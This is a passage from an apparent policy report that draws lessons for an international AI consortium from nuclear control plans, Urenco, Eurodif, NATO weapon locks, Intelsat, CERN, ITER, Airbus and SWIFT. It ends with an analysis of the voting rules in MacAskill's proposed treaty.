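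They therefore proposed that no country should run such plants. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as their plan became known, described a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, do all the mining, and own the plants that could make bomb material. Countries and companies could get licences for safer work, such as running research reactors, and would lease the material from the Authority. Inspection would become much easier, because any uranium mine outside the Authority would be illegal whatever its purpose, so inspectors would only have to find it. The MAGIC proposal to ban all large training runs outside a single facility rests on the same reasoning.

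*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed spreading the Authority's plants among countries in a "strategic balance", because a host country might one day seize the plants on its territory, and a UN guard could be little more than a token against its army. If that happened, other countries would have similar plants on their territory. The seizure would also be an obvious warning. The country would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war, whereas a government that seized a running AI model could use it the same day.

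The plan relied on two technical claims, and only one of them was right. Barnard and colleagues argued that nobody could make atomic energy on a large scale without uranium, which gave the Authority something definite to control. The problem would be vastly harder, they said, if clay or iron could be used instead. But they also thought the Authority could "denature" its material so that power stations could use it and bomb makers couldn't. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) say in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of this period and its lessons for AI, that this isn't technically possible. A consortium that relies on sealed chips to protect its model takes a similar risk that its technical safeguard won't work.

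### Why the talks failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position to the UN. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority but added swift punishment for violators, which no country would be able to veto. The UN Charter let each of the five great powers, including the Soviet Union, block such penalties. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons, destroying existing bombs within three months and keeping the veto.

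The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who should act first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would dispose of its bombs only after the control system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that the first step was a survey of Soviet resources, and that the Americans would give up nothing comparable in return. They call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have learned what the Soviets had and then stopped. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that his government was asking Moscow to show its only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium, before deciding whether to go on playing. The Soviet plan, by contrast, would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check on the Soviet Union.

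A country that had the leading AI model would be in the American position. In MacAskill's plan, for example, countries outside the project would have to show that they weren't training very large models, while the United States would keep a majority of the votes. The outside countries might reasonably ask to see the split key and shutdown switches working before agreeing.

Baruch cared most about the veto. Time's article *Faces to the Sun*, published that month, reports that other delegates privately called his clause unrealistic. Several prominent Americans thought it hardly mattered. Wallace argued that if a country broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including declaring war, regardless of how the Security Council voted. A voting rule can help settle disputes among members who still obey the treaty, but it can't do much about a member that has decided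 to break it.

Inspection was the hardest problem. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned Molotov that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. In November Molotov suggested adding permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. Holloway doesn't take this as evidence that either man thought an agreement possible or desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection scheme could have satisfied both sides, because one thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to what it saw as a mortal danger.

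If protected chips could reliably prove which program they were running, governments could check on each other's AI while revealing less than nuclear inspections would have required in 1946.

The UN's atomic energy commission approved a plan for international control of atomic energy at the end of December 1946, with ten countries in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, which effectively ended it. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

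Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the plan failed for several reasons, each of which might have been enough. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb to defend Europe and expected to stay ahead for years. So better drafting probably wouldn't have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against concluding from this single case that world ownership can never work. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about superintelligent AI, suggests that partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. Governments did roughly that in 1957, when they created the IAEA, which inspects nuclear activities but doesn't own the world's uranium.

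### Urenco and the man who copied its machines

Joint ownership did work for three friendly countries, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. Each had been developing the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the lighter U-235 from heavier uranium. They signed a treaty at Almelo on 4 March 1970, which the UK government published as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). The treaty led to Urenco, a company that still sells enriched uranium to power stations.

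According to WISE, an anti-nuclear campaign group, the three governments agreed in 1969 that each would build its own pilot plant. But West Germany's stood at Almelo, beside the Dutch one, and until Gronau started up in 1985 the Germans owned a share of machines that were all in their partners' countries. A joint committee of the governments supervises their company, Urenco, and has to agree unanimously, so each government can block a transfer of the technology. When the French company Areva wanted to use the centrifuges, the three governments and France signed a further treaty in 2005. Urenco's machines in the United States were supplied as "black boxes", which the Americans may run but not copy.

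The governments formally restricted access to the technology but failed to keep it secret. In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in Amsterdam at FDO, an engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. A secret government inquiry in 1979 concluded that he had been able to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges. Argos (2004), a Dutch radio programme that obtained the inquiry's report, adds that he may have seen drawings of the most modern centrifuge of the time.

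Stop Wapenhandel's *Key Khan network middleman convicted* reports that FDO moved Khan to another post in 1975 after his intentions aroused suspicion, and that he then suddenly left. He later led Pakistan's enrichment programme. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison. SpaceWar reports that the verdict was overturned two years later on a technicality and that the Dutch government declined to pursue the matter.

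Pakistan's first centrifuge, the P-1, copied a Urenco design. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2006) relays an account that Pakistan had switched to another Urenco design by about 1985. Khan's network later sold machines and parts abroad. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* reports Libya's admission that it bought its first batch in 1997, enough for at least 220 machines. Iran also admitted in 2003 that it had received drawings and components from middlemen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*.

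It isn't clear how much of this to blame on joint ownership. A purely Dutch project would also have had subcontractors, and one of them might have hired Khan. But Khan had worked in the Netherlands, and the Los Angeles Times reports that the equipment in Libya was based on designs from Urenco's German affiliate as well as its Dutch unit. This suggests that pooling the technology exposed each partner's secrets to the carelessness of the others. A consortium that shared its training methods among members' laboratories would run the same risk, even if it had split the key to the weights perfectly.

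Khan's theft was also less damaging than a theft of weights would be. He left with designs and, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005), knowledge of the companies that sold the parts. Pakistan still had to buy or make thousands of machines and run them for years. The Harvard nuclear expert Matthew Bunn told the Christian Science Monitor that there is no secret to making a nuclear bomb and that the hard part is getting the material. A thief who has an AI model's weights already has the hard part and can skip the training.

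### A share in a plant that never delivered

France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden set up Eurodif in 1973 to enrich uranium at Tricastin in southern France. Sweden withdrew, and in 1975 the Shah's Iran took over Sweden's 10% share through a joint company with France. Iran also lent $1 billion towards the plant and was entitled to a tenth of the output. France supplied the technology and ran the site, so the other shareholders had a stake in the plant without possessing it, much like Brisa and Corran under the joint-company treaty.

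After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government abandoned most of the Shah's nuclear programme and stopped paying. When it later wanted its share of the uranium, France refused. Each government thought the other had broken the agreement first. In 1991 they settled the dispute over Iran's loan to France, which France repaid with interest. Iran kept its shares but never received any enriched uranium.

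Iran's change of government and its failure to pay make this an imperfect test of France's good faith. Still, Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as a reason for enriching uranium at home. A country that buys a share in a jointly owned AI model might ask whether it would keep its access after a revolution or a quarrel with the host. Even if a treaty guaranteed access, the country would depend on the host to provide it.

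### The fuel bank and the consortium for Iran

In 2004, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked a group of experts whether countries could share enrichment plants instead of each building its own. The group published *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (INFCIRC/640) in February 2005. The group judged each arrangement mainly by whether it made the spread of weapons less likely and whether members could count on getting their fuel. It also compared who would host the plant, who would have access to the technology, how far members would take part in running the plant, and what special inspections or other inducements each arrangement would need.

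Those questions suit an AI consortium well. The group also saw that the two main aims can conflict. A member is most certain of its supply when the plant is on its own territory, but that is also where its government could most easily take the plant over. The experts thought a takeover would be harder at a jointly run plant with staff from several countries, because the partners would be watching each other.

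They described five steps, from relying on ordinary commercial contracts, through supply guarantees backed by the IAEA, to turning national plants into joint ones and building new regional ones. Governments have mostly stopped at the guarantees. Russia opened a centre at Angarsk in Siberia where other countries can buy shares without learning the technology, and it keeps a fuel reserve there. The IAEA opened its own bank at Oskemen, Kazakhstan, in 2017 and received the uranium for it in 2019. The bank holds up to 90 tonnes, enough to run one large reactor for about three years. Donors, including the American investor Warren Buffett, gave about $150 million for it.

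A country can buy from the bank if its normal supply has failed for political reasons, it has accepted full IAEA inspections, and the IAEA has not found that it diverted material. No country had bought from the bank by 2025. The commercial market works well, so most customers don't need a reserve, and some governments suspect that such schemes are meant to discourage them from enriching uranium themselves. The bank's modest purpose probably helped it get built. No country has to give up a plant, and the bank's fuel would need much more enrichment before it could be used in a bomb.

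The more ambitious idea came up again in 2025, when the United States and Iran were negotiating over Iran's enrichment programme. Press reports described an American proposal in late May for a regional consortium that would enrich uranium for Iran and its neighbours. The United States wanted enrichment inside Iran to end, while Iranian officials said a consortium could add to domestic enrichment but not replace it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, publicly rejected the offer on 4 June. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next round of talks. The two sides still had not agreed where to put the plant or who would run it when the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June.

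### What a lock on a bomb can do

NATO has the most experience of keeping something dangerous locked up in another country. The United States is thought to keep about a hundred nuclear bombs at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. American troops guard them, and in a war allied pilots would drop some of them. Only the American president can release the bombs, but an ally can refuse to fly the mission. The allies also help plan how NATO would use them. The arrangement is called "nuclear sharing", but the United States alone has custody of the bombs.

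Two kinds of lock have protected such weapons.

- **Dual key.** From 1959 to 1963 British crews operated American Thor missiles in England. A British officer had one key and an American officer had the other, and a launch needed both. This is a two-of-two threshold scheme made of metal.
- **Permissive action link.** This is a coded lock inside the weapon that prevents it from arming. President Kennedy ordered such locks for weapons in Europe in 1962, after visitors from the US Congress had found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and very lightly guarded. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong codes.

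The dual key let either government stop a launch. The coded lock restrains the host country, thieves and even the American soldiers on the base, but not the government that has the codes. A consortium would want a system like the dual key, but with more keys.

Neither lock prevents a host from taking the weapon. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, the authorities cut the power to the Incirlik air base, where the United States is thought to keep bombs, and arrested its Turkish commander. No one seized the bombs, but the episode showed how much the guards depended on their host. A host that took a bomb couldn't set it off at once, but it could dismantle the bomb and try to build a new one from the material. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range warheads on its territory, while Moscow kept the codes. Ukraine could probably have bypassed the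 locks eventually, but it gave the warheads up by 1996 in return for money, fuel and security assurances.

In one respect, encryption protects a model better than a coded lock protects a bomb, because a host that seized the encrypted file without the key would have nothing to salvage. But a model has to be unlocked to be of any use, while a bomb can stay locked for its entire life.

### Why weights are harder to control than uranium

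Inspectors can weigh uranium. Enrichment sorts it without creating or destroying any, so the U-235 that goes into a plant has to come out somewhere:

$$F x_F = P x_P + W x_W$$

F, P and W are the weights of the feed, product and waste, and each x is the proportion of U-235 in one of them. Suppose a plant takes in 10,000 kg of natural uranium, which is 0.711% U-235, and makes fuel at 4.5% and waste at 0.25%.

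| | Uranium | Proportion of U-235 | U-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 10,000 kg | 0.711% | 71.1 kg |
| Product | 1,085 kg | 4.5% | 48.8 kg |
| Waste | 8,915 kg | 0.25% | 22.3 kg |

If the operator secretly removed 200 kg of the product, the inspectors would find 9 kg less U-235 than they expected. Measurements have errors, so small thefts from a large plant can go unnoticed, but a big one shows up in the accounts. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged. Inspectors could check logs, network traffic and signed attestations from the chips, but they could not detect the copying by measuring what is left, as they can with uranium.

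A reactor also uses up its fuel, so a supplier that distrusts a customer can refuse the next delivery, and the customer eventually has to shut the reactor down. Answering questions doesn't use up a model's weights, so a consortium that hands them over loses this leverage. It keeps the leverage only if it runs the model itself and lets members send in questions, as in the first of Belfield's two routes.

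His second route would send licensed copies abroad, as an enrichment plant sends out fuel. The analogy is weakest here, because a country needs an enrichment plant, which is expensive and fairly hard to hide, to turn reactor fuel into bomb material, while a licensed body can remove a model's safeguards with some fine-tuning on the same chips it uses to run the model.

Zaidi and Dafoe list further differences. Governments controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies develop most AI and already sell it around the world. People had seen what an atomic bomb does to a city, while some of the accidents that researchers fear from AI are still theoretical. The strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which the value of better AI levels off, so a country that is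 behind may have less reason to settle for an agreement.

Chips resemble uranium more closely than model weights do, because they are physical, scarce and countable. Their supply chain is also more concentrated than that of nuclear-related goods. Belfield notes that each good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which governments coordinate nuclear exports, has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Governments that tracked chips could therefore learn a lot about who can train a frontier model, but much less about who has a copy of one, because the same chips can run any model loaded onto them.

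## How did Intelsat, CERN and other jointly owned bodies work out?

Governments have shared technologies less dangerous than enriched uranium, including communications satellites, particle accelerators and a fusion reactor. Companies have built airliners together, and banks own the network that carries their payment messages. These bodies have decades of experience with sharing costs, voting and disputes among members, though most had few secrets to protect.

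### An American system with foreign shareholders

In 1962 the US Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat) to build a worldwide satellite system with other countries. Comsat was a private company, although the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), the United States wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union, which was ahead in the space race but behind in communications satellites. It also wanted to stop AT&T, which ran most American telephone services, from building a private system that mainly linked rich countries.

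A US Senate report gives a different reason, that individual companies were unwilling to take the financial risk. Both reasons could be true, since a worldwide system was a riskier business than a transatlantic one.

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they bargained as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The Americans insisted on bringing in Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight. Fifteen countries signed the interim agreements on 20 August 1964, according to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010). The organisation they formed became known as Intelsat.

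Each member had a quota, based on its expected use of the satellites, which fixed its share of the costs, its share of the satellites and its votes. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and 15 other countries the rest. (Hadshar and MacAskill put the American share at 60.1%.)

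Intelsat's other members had only 39 votes between them, so they could never outvote the United States. But on fourteen subjects, including budgets, charges and the type of satellite, the United States needed another 12.5 votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If members had not agreed on certain urgent matters after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5, which those three could meet without Europe. Britain, with 8.4 votes, could not meet it alone. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

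Comsat also managed the system. It drew up the budgets, chose the contractors and signed the contracts, but needed the members' approval for any contract above $500,000. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives described the early Intelsat as a consortium that could act only through Comsat.

Members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own satellites. The agreement excluded anything to do with launchers, which could also carry nuclear warheads, so the United States did not share its rocket technology.

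### Votes that followed use

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they expected to be in a stronger position later, when the United States had promised to negotiate permanent ones. Those talks began in 1969 and took longer than planned. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise, and the permanent terms, set out in the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), took effect in 1973.

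| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61%, and never less than about 50.6% as new members joined | The American share of use, up to 40% |
| Needed for an important decision | The American votes plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 on some matters after 60 days | Four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |
| Could the others decide without the United States? | No | Yes, if no more than three governors held out |
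| Manager | Comsat | Comsat until 1979, then Intelsat's own staff |

Under the new rules, Intelsat adjusted each member's share to match its use of the satellites, so a country that used them more had to put in more capital and received more votes. In 1999, for example, 22% of Intelsat's traffic went to or from the United States (Katkin, 2005, *Communication Breakdown?*). Comsat therefore supplied 22% of the capital and had about 22% of the votes on the board, which was no longer enough to block a decision. A separate assembly, in which every country had one vote, set general policy.

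This arrangement was fair and caused few quarrels about who should pay. It would suit a consortium that charged its members for using an AI model. But under the same rule, a country whose companies used the model heavily would gain control over it, and over people who used it less because they were poor.

### How the founder ended the monopoly

Intelsat's members were supposed to consult it before setting up international satellite systems of their own, to avoid "significant economic harm" to the shared one. The agreement let the assembly respond only with recommendations. Intelsat approved regional systems in Europe, South-East Asia and the Middle East.

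In November 1984 President Reagan decided that satellite systems separate from Intelsat were in America's national interest. Two months later Intelsat passed a resolution urging members not to join any that linked the United States with Europe. All 109 members except the United States supported it, but American regulators soon approved a competitor. PanAmSat launched its first satellite in 1988, the same year AT&T completed the first fibre-optic cable across an ocean. By 1999 Intelsat owned 17 of more than 200 commercial satellites in high orbit.

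Competitors complained that Intelsat paid no taxes and was immune from lawsuits. Its managers complained that they had to reach consensus among more than 140 members while private rivals could act immediately. In 1999 Intelsat announced that it would become a private company.

In 2000, Congress passed the ORBIT Act, which made the American licences of Intelsat's successor company depend on whether it privatised the way Congress wanted. A 2004 commentary in the trade magazine Satellite Today, *IPO Would Unshackle Intelsat From ORBIT Act*, objected that the law let the United States impose its will on the other 145 countries. The United States had lost its veto on Intelsat's board, but it still had leverage because the successor company needed the American market.

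GAO's *Telecommunications* (2004), a report by the US government's audit office, describes Intelsat's privatisation. In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites to a company in Bermuda, and its members received shares in proportion to their investments. Comsat had the largest holding, 21.8%. A small treaty organisation remained to ensure the company kept serving poor and isolated countries. Private investors bought the company in 2005 for $5 billion.

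### What carries over to AI

Hadshar and MacAskill call Intelsat a proof of concept for a joint project to build a technology of commercial and strategic importance. They don't claim that such a project would be desirable for AGI, but they think a small group of allies could set one up quickly under interim agreements, with weighted votes that protect American control and give the others some influence. They also point out that Intelsat changed the technology. AT&T had worked on lower satellites that needed expensive ground stations, while Intelsat put its satellites in a high orbit that suited poorer countries.

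Intelsat's history supports Hadshar and MacAskill on speed. It was founded two years after the American law and covered every continent five years later. But the talks were quick partly because the Europeans had little to bargain with. Hadshar and MacAskill concede that the chip supply chain gives allies more leverage over AI, and that they might hold out for better terms.

The offer of American control at first and less of it later also depended on everyone expecting the American lead in satellites to shrink. Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge that a government that expected its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to promise such a handover. A government that had gained a decisive lead would also have less reason to keep the promise.

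The United States also could not offer the service without other countries. It needed ground stations abroad and radio frequencies, which were allocated by an international body in which each country had one vote. An AI company can sell its services abroad with little more than an internet connection, so most countries have no comparable leverage over it.

The biggest difference between Intelsat and an AI consortium is that a member leaving Intelsat could not take a copy of the satellites, so Intelsat never had to solve the main problem of shared custody. A member could withdraw on three months' notice after settling its debts. It might take some technical knowledge with it, but it would lose the satellite service and need a rocket to launch a replacement. A member that left an AI consortium with a copy of the weights would lose only later versions.

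Intelsat did not have to keep anyone from obtaining a weapon. Its permanent agreement exempted satellites used only for national security, and governments launched their own. When the United States licensed competitors, Intelsat lost business and customers had more choice. If the leading member of an AI consortium licensed private companies to train rival frontier models, the other members would be back in the race they had joined the consortium to avoid.

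Intelsat is good evidence that countries can finance and govern a shared service under one country's leadership, but weak evidence that they could keep a dangerous model in joint custody.

### CERN had no secrets to keep

Twelve European governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Its convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Each member state has one vote in the governing council, while contributions depend mainly on national income. Germany pays about a fifth of the members' contributions and has the same vote as Estonia.

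Large countries can accept equal votes on CERN's council because the votes concern budgets and scientific equipment. A government that is outvoted may have to help pay for an accelerator it didn't want, but its neighbours won't gain a military advantage. If the council decided who could use a very powerful AI model, the large contributors would probably demand more votes or a veto.

CERN's founders avoided the problem of secrecy by choosing a field with few secrets, at a time when governments kept nuclear weapons research in national programs. Thousands of visiting scientists can come and go because nearly everything a spy could steal will be published anyway. A "CERN for AI" that guarded its weights, as Brundage proposes, could share costs the way CERN does, but it would need to vet visitors and restrict what they saw, much as a weapons laboratory does.

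CERN has also had to exclude people. It suspended Russia's status as a non-voting observer after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The council then decided not to renew Russia's cooperation agreement, which ended on 30 November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost access, although CERN kept its agreement with an international research institute at Dubna, near Moscow.

Russian scientists kept everything they had already learned and can still read CERN's papers, but they lost the use of its machines. An AI consortium could exclude a former partner in the same way only if it had kept the model on its own computers.

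CERN is also slow by the standards of AI. The council approved its largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, in 1994, and scientists switched it on in 2008. The delay mattered less than it would in AI because no competitor was about to make the machine obsolete.

### ITER and Airbus divided the work

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. It began with a meeting between Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, but the members signed the treaty only in 2006. The EU pays about 45% of the construction costs, and the other six members, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, each pay about 9%.

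ITER's members contribute mostly by making parts and shipping them to France. Each government can spend the money at home, and its companies learn to make the equipment. But components from different countries have to fit together. South Korea and Europe, for example, divided the nine sections of the reactor's steel vessel between them. In 2022 ITER disclosed that the first sections had misshapen edges and that cooling pipes on another component were cracked, and the repairs took years.

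When ITER's members signed the treaty, they expected to start the reactor in 2016 and spend about €5 billion on construction. Under the schedule ITER presented in 2024, research is due to begin in 2034 and the first experiments with the full fusion fuel in 2039. That schedule added about €5 billion to a cost that most estimates already put at around €20 billion or more. Nobody knows the exact total, because each member pays for its own parts at its own prices. The US Department of Energy once estimated $65 billion, which ITER disputed.

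Sharing did not cause all of ITER's delays, since ITER is the first machine of its kind and purely national nuclear projects also run late. But an AI consortium that accepted contributions of chips, data and staff could have similar trouble combining them, and a model that arrived even one year late would be behind the frontier.

ITER has kept its members better than CERN kept its Russian partners. Russia remained a full member after 2022 and continued to deliver parts. The treaty barred members from leaving during its first ten years. After that, any member except the host can leave but must still pay its share of construction. Funding has been less reliable. The United States left the project during the design stage in the late 1990s and rejoined in 2003, and in 2008 Congress cut nearly all of that year's American contribution. The treaty obliged governments to pay, but the other members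 had no practical way to collect.

Airbus had more commercial success. France and West Germany agreed in 1969 to build an airliner together, and their companies formed a partnership the next year. A Spanish company joined in 1971 and British Aerospace in 1979. After that, the French and German partners each owned 37.9%, the British 20% and the Spanish 4.2%.

Airbus's shareholders were also its suppliers. Britain built the wings, Germany much of the fuselage and Spain parts of the tail, while France built the cockpit and assembled the aircraft in Toulouse. No partner could easily build the whole aircraft without the others, so the arrangement resembled an AI model whose layers are divided among several states. The division of work also caused disputes. Germany wanted final assembly work too, and got some in Hamburg for newer aircraft.

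Each Airbus partner knew what its own parts cost but didn't have to tell the others, and it could profit by charging the partnership more. An AI consortium that hired one of its own shareholders to train the model would have the same problem. The partners eventually merged most of their businesses, and in 2001 Airbus became an ordinary integrated company. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, sold its 20% in 2006.

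The old national divisions survived the merger for a time. In 2006 Airbus announced long delays to its largest aircraft, the A380, caused partly by wiring that didn't fit because engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse had used different versions of the same design software. It expected the delays to cut its profits by almost €5 billion over four years. Airbus still became Boeing's equal, which none of the partners would probably have managed alone, but it had decades to do so and received large government loans.

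### SWIFT served a government its owners had not chosen

SWIFT carries payment instructions between banks but doesn't hold the money. In 1973, 239 banks from 15 countries founded it as a cooperative under Belgian law, and more than 11,000 institutions now use it. As at Intelsat, members' shares depend on how much they use the system. No country can have more than two of the 25 seats on the board. The central banks of the largest economies, led by Belgium's central bank, supervise the company.

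SWIFT's formal rules make it hard for any one party to control. But it kept copies of its messages in two data centres, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, in case one failed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed data from the American centre. SWIFT handed over large amounts, and the public learned of it only when the *New York Times* and other newspapers reported it in 2006.

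SWIFT later opened a centre in Switzerland so that messages within Europe no longer had to be stored in America. The European Parliament rejected an agreement on American access to the data in February 2010 and approved a revised one that July. American investigators can still obtain European data, but the EU's police agency checks their requests.

The Americans got the data without a vote on SWIFT's board because a copy was stored on US territory. A consortium that kept complete copies of its model in several countries for safety would be open to the same kind of pressure in each of them.

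Governments also used SWIFT to punish other countries. In 2012 it disconnected Iranian banks after the EU ordered it to, while the US Congress was considering sanctions against SWIFT itself. The banks returned in 2016 under the nuclear agreement with Iran. When the United States left that agreement and restored its sanctions in 2018, the EU told European companies not to comply. SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks anyway. It cited the stability of the financial system, but it presumably had more to lose by defying the United States than by defying the EU.

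In 2022 the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks and later added more, though it initially spared Gazprombank, which handled Europe's payments for gas. Russia had started building its own messaging system after Western politicians first threatened to cut it off in 2014, and China launched its own payment system in 2015. Countries that fear exclusion from a shared AI model might also invest in a replacement, which would weaken any agreement not to build rivals.

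### The five bodies compared

| | Speed of founding | Leader's share | Exit of a member | Pressure by one state | Was the technology closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Two years to interim agreements, nine more to permanent ones in force | United States: 61% of votes at first, 22% in 1999 | Three months' notice, after settling debts | The United States licensed rivals and set conditions for privatisation | Rockets yes; satellite inventions shared among members |
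| CERN | About five years from the first proposal | One vote each; Germany pays about a fifth | Spain left in the 1960s and rejoined in 1983 | Little; the council decided jointly to end cooperation with Russia | No, CERN publishes its results |
| ITER | 21 years from the first summit to the treaty | EU: about 45% of construction costs | Only after ten years, and the leaver still pays for construction | The United States withheld most of a year's money | Shared among members |
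| Airbus | About three years from the first agreement between governments | France and Germany: 37.9% each from 1979 | Britain's government left in 1969; a British company joined in 1979 and its successor sold out in 2006 | Governments bargained over jobs and assembly lines | Mostly, with each partner guarding its own part |
| SWIFT | Four years from founding to first messages | Shares follow use; at most two of 25 board seats per country | Sanctioned banks were disconnected | The United States obtained data and pressed for the exclusion of Iranian banks | Messages were confidential, except from the US Treasury |

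## Who would decide how the model is used, and by what vote?

One voting rule is unlikely to suit every decision an AI consortium would make. It would make some decisions every day and others perhaps once, and it could never undo a release of the weights, whereas Intelsat's members could usually repair a bad decision with money. MacAskill's plan for Forethought has the most detailed rules. It requires two thirds of the votes for a list of "major decisions" and a simple majority for the rest.

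| Decision | Can the members undo it? | Rule in MacAskill's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday access: accounts, quotas and prices | Yes, within hours | Simple majority, since he doesn't list it as major |
| Banned uses | Yes, for future requests | Simple majority, unless the ban is part of the model's instructions |
| The model's instructions, or "model spec" | Yes, but retraining takes time | Two thirds |
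| Emergency shut-off | Yes, if the switch destroys nothing | No vote; the leaders of every founding country have access to switches |
| Release of the weights | No | Two thirds |
| Admission of a member | Only if they can expel it again | Open to any investor who accepts the rules, unless two thirds exclude it |
| Expulsion of a member | Yes, by readmitting it | None |

MacAskill's draft treaty gives members a right to buy access to the models that the organisation opens up, but it doesn't fix a price or an amount. With 52% of the votes, the United States could set prices and quotas alone. If a government quarrelled with Washington, its hospitals might keep their accounts but be limited to ten questions a day.

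### Counting the votes

Belfield considers three voting rules: unanimity, one vote per member, and votes that depend partly on contributions, as at the International Monetary Fund. He expects the United States to reject all three. MacAskill would weight the voting so heavily toward the United States that it couldn't lose a vote.

The United States has 52% of the shares, the other eight founders together have 15%, countries in good standing have 10%, and 23% is for sale. Shareholders other than the United States can together have at most 48%, so they cannot pass even an ordinary decision without it. The nine founders together have 67%, a third of a point more than a major decision requires. If one of the other eight refused, the United States would probably have to find votes elsewhere.

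These percentages are calculated as if every share carried a vote, but companies' shares don't. If companies bought all 23%, only 77 points would count, and the United States would have 52/77 of the votes, or about 67.5%. It could then make every major decision alone. The same would be true on the first day, before anyone had bought shares.

It is also unclear whether the countries in good standing would vote. MacAskill reserves shares for them but limits board seats to countries with more than 1% of the investment.

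| Who votes besides the nine founders | Points that count | American share |
|---|---|---|
| Countries in good standing, and governments that bought all 23% | 100 | 52% |
| Countries in good standing, and governments that bought 1% | 78 | 66.7% |
| Countries in good standing only | 77 | 67.5% |
| Nobody | 67 | 77.6% |

Other governments would have to buy more than one point to take away the American two-thirds majority, or more than eleven if the countries in good standing had no votes.

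A second condition in MacAskill's main text would prevent this. Two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, must also agree to any major decision. The United States would then need five partners, and any four founders could block it. Intelsat used a similar double test once, to bring its permanent terms into force. According to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, two thirds of the existing members had to accept the terms, and those members had to hold two thirds of the quotas.

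But MacAskill leaves the second condition out of his draft treaty. This is probably an oversight, and it matters because amending the treaty is a major decision, which a United States with 67.5% of the votes could make by itself.

Enforcement is also on the major list, so the United States could veto any penalty for its own violations. Baruch wanted to abolish this kind of veto in 1946. The usual remedy is to bar an accused member from voting on its own case. The other members would then need 32 of the remaining 48 points to act against the United States, and the eight founders would hold 15 of those 48.

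Somebody also has to decide which decisions are major. If a founder's army asked for a version of the model that refuses fewer requests, the other members might call this a new deployment, while the army called it a technical adjustment. MacAskill gives no procedure for settling this, and if a simple majority settled it, the United States could choose which voting rule applied. Intelsat had a better arrangement, according to the copy of its agreement published by JAXA, Japan's space agency. The chairman ruled on whether a question was substantive, and two thirds of the governors present, with one vote each, could overrule him.

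Intelsat's voting rule would also help here. It capped any one governor's votes at 40% and divided the excess equally among the other governors. Under such a rule, the United States would always need at least 26.7 more percentage points of the vote to pass a major decision, however few shares other governments had bought, though it could still block one. But the United States might not join on these terms, since MacAskill gives it a majority because he doubts that it would join for less.

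Even without a cap, much depends on the formula for allocating votes. Hadshar and MacAskill explain that Intelsat based its first quotas on long-distance telephone traffic, including domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. Calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico therefore raised the American share. An AI consortium that allocated votes by chips, money or number of users could face a similar argument over what to count.

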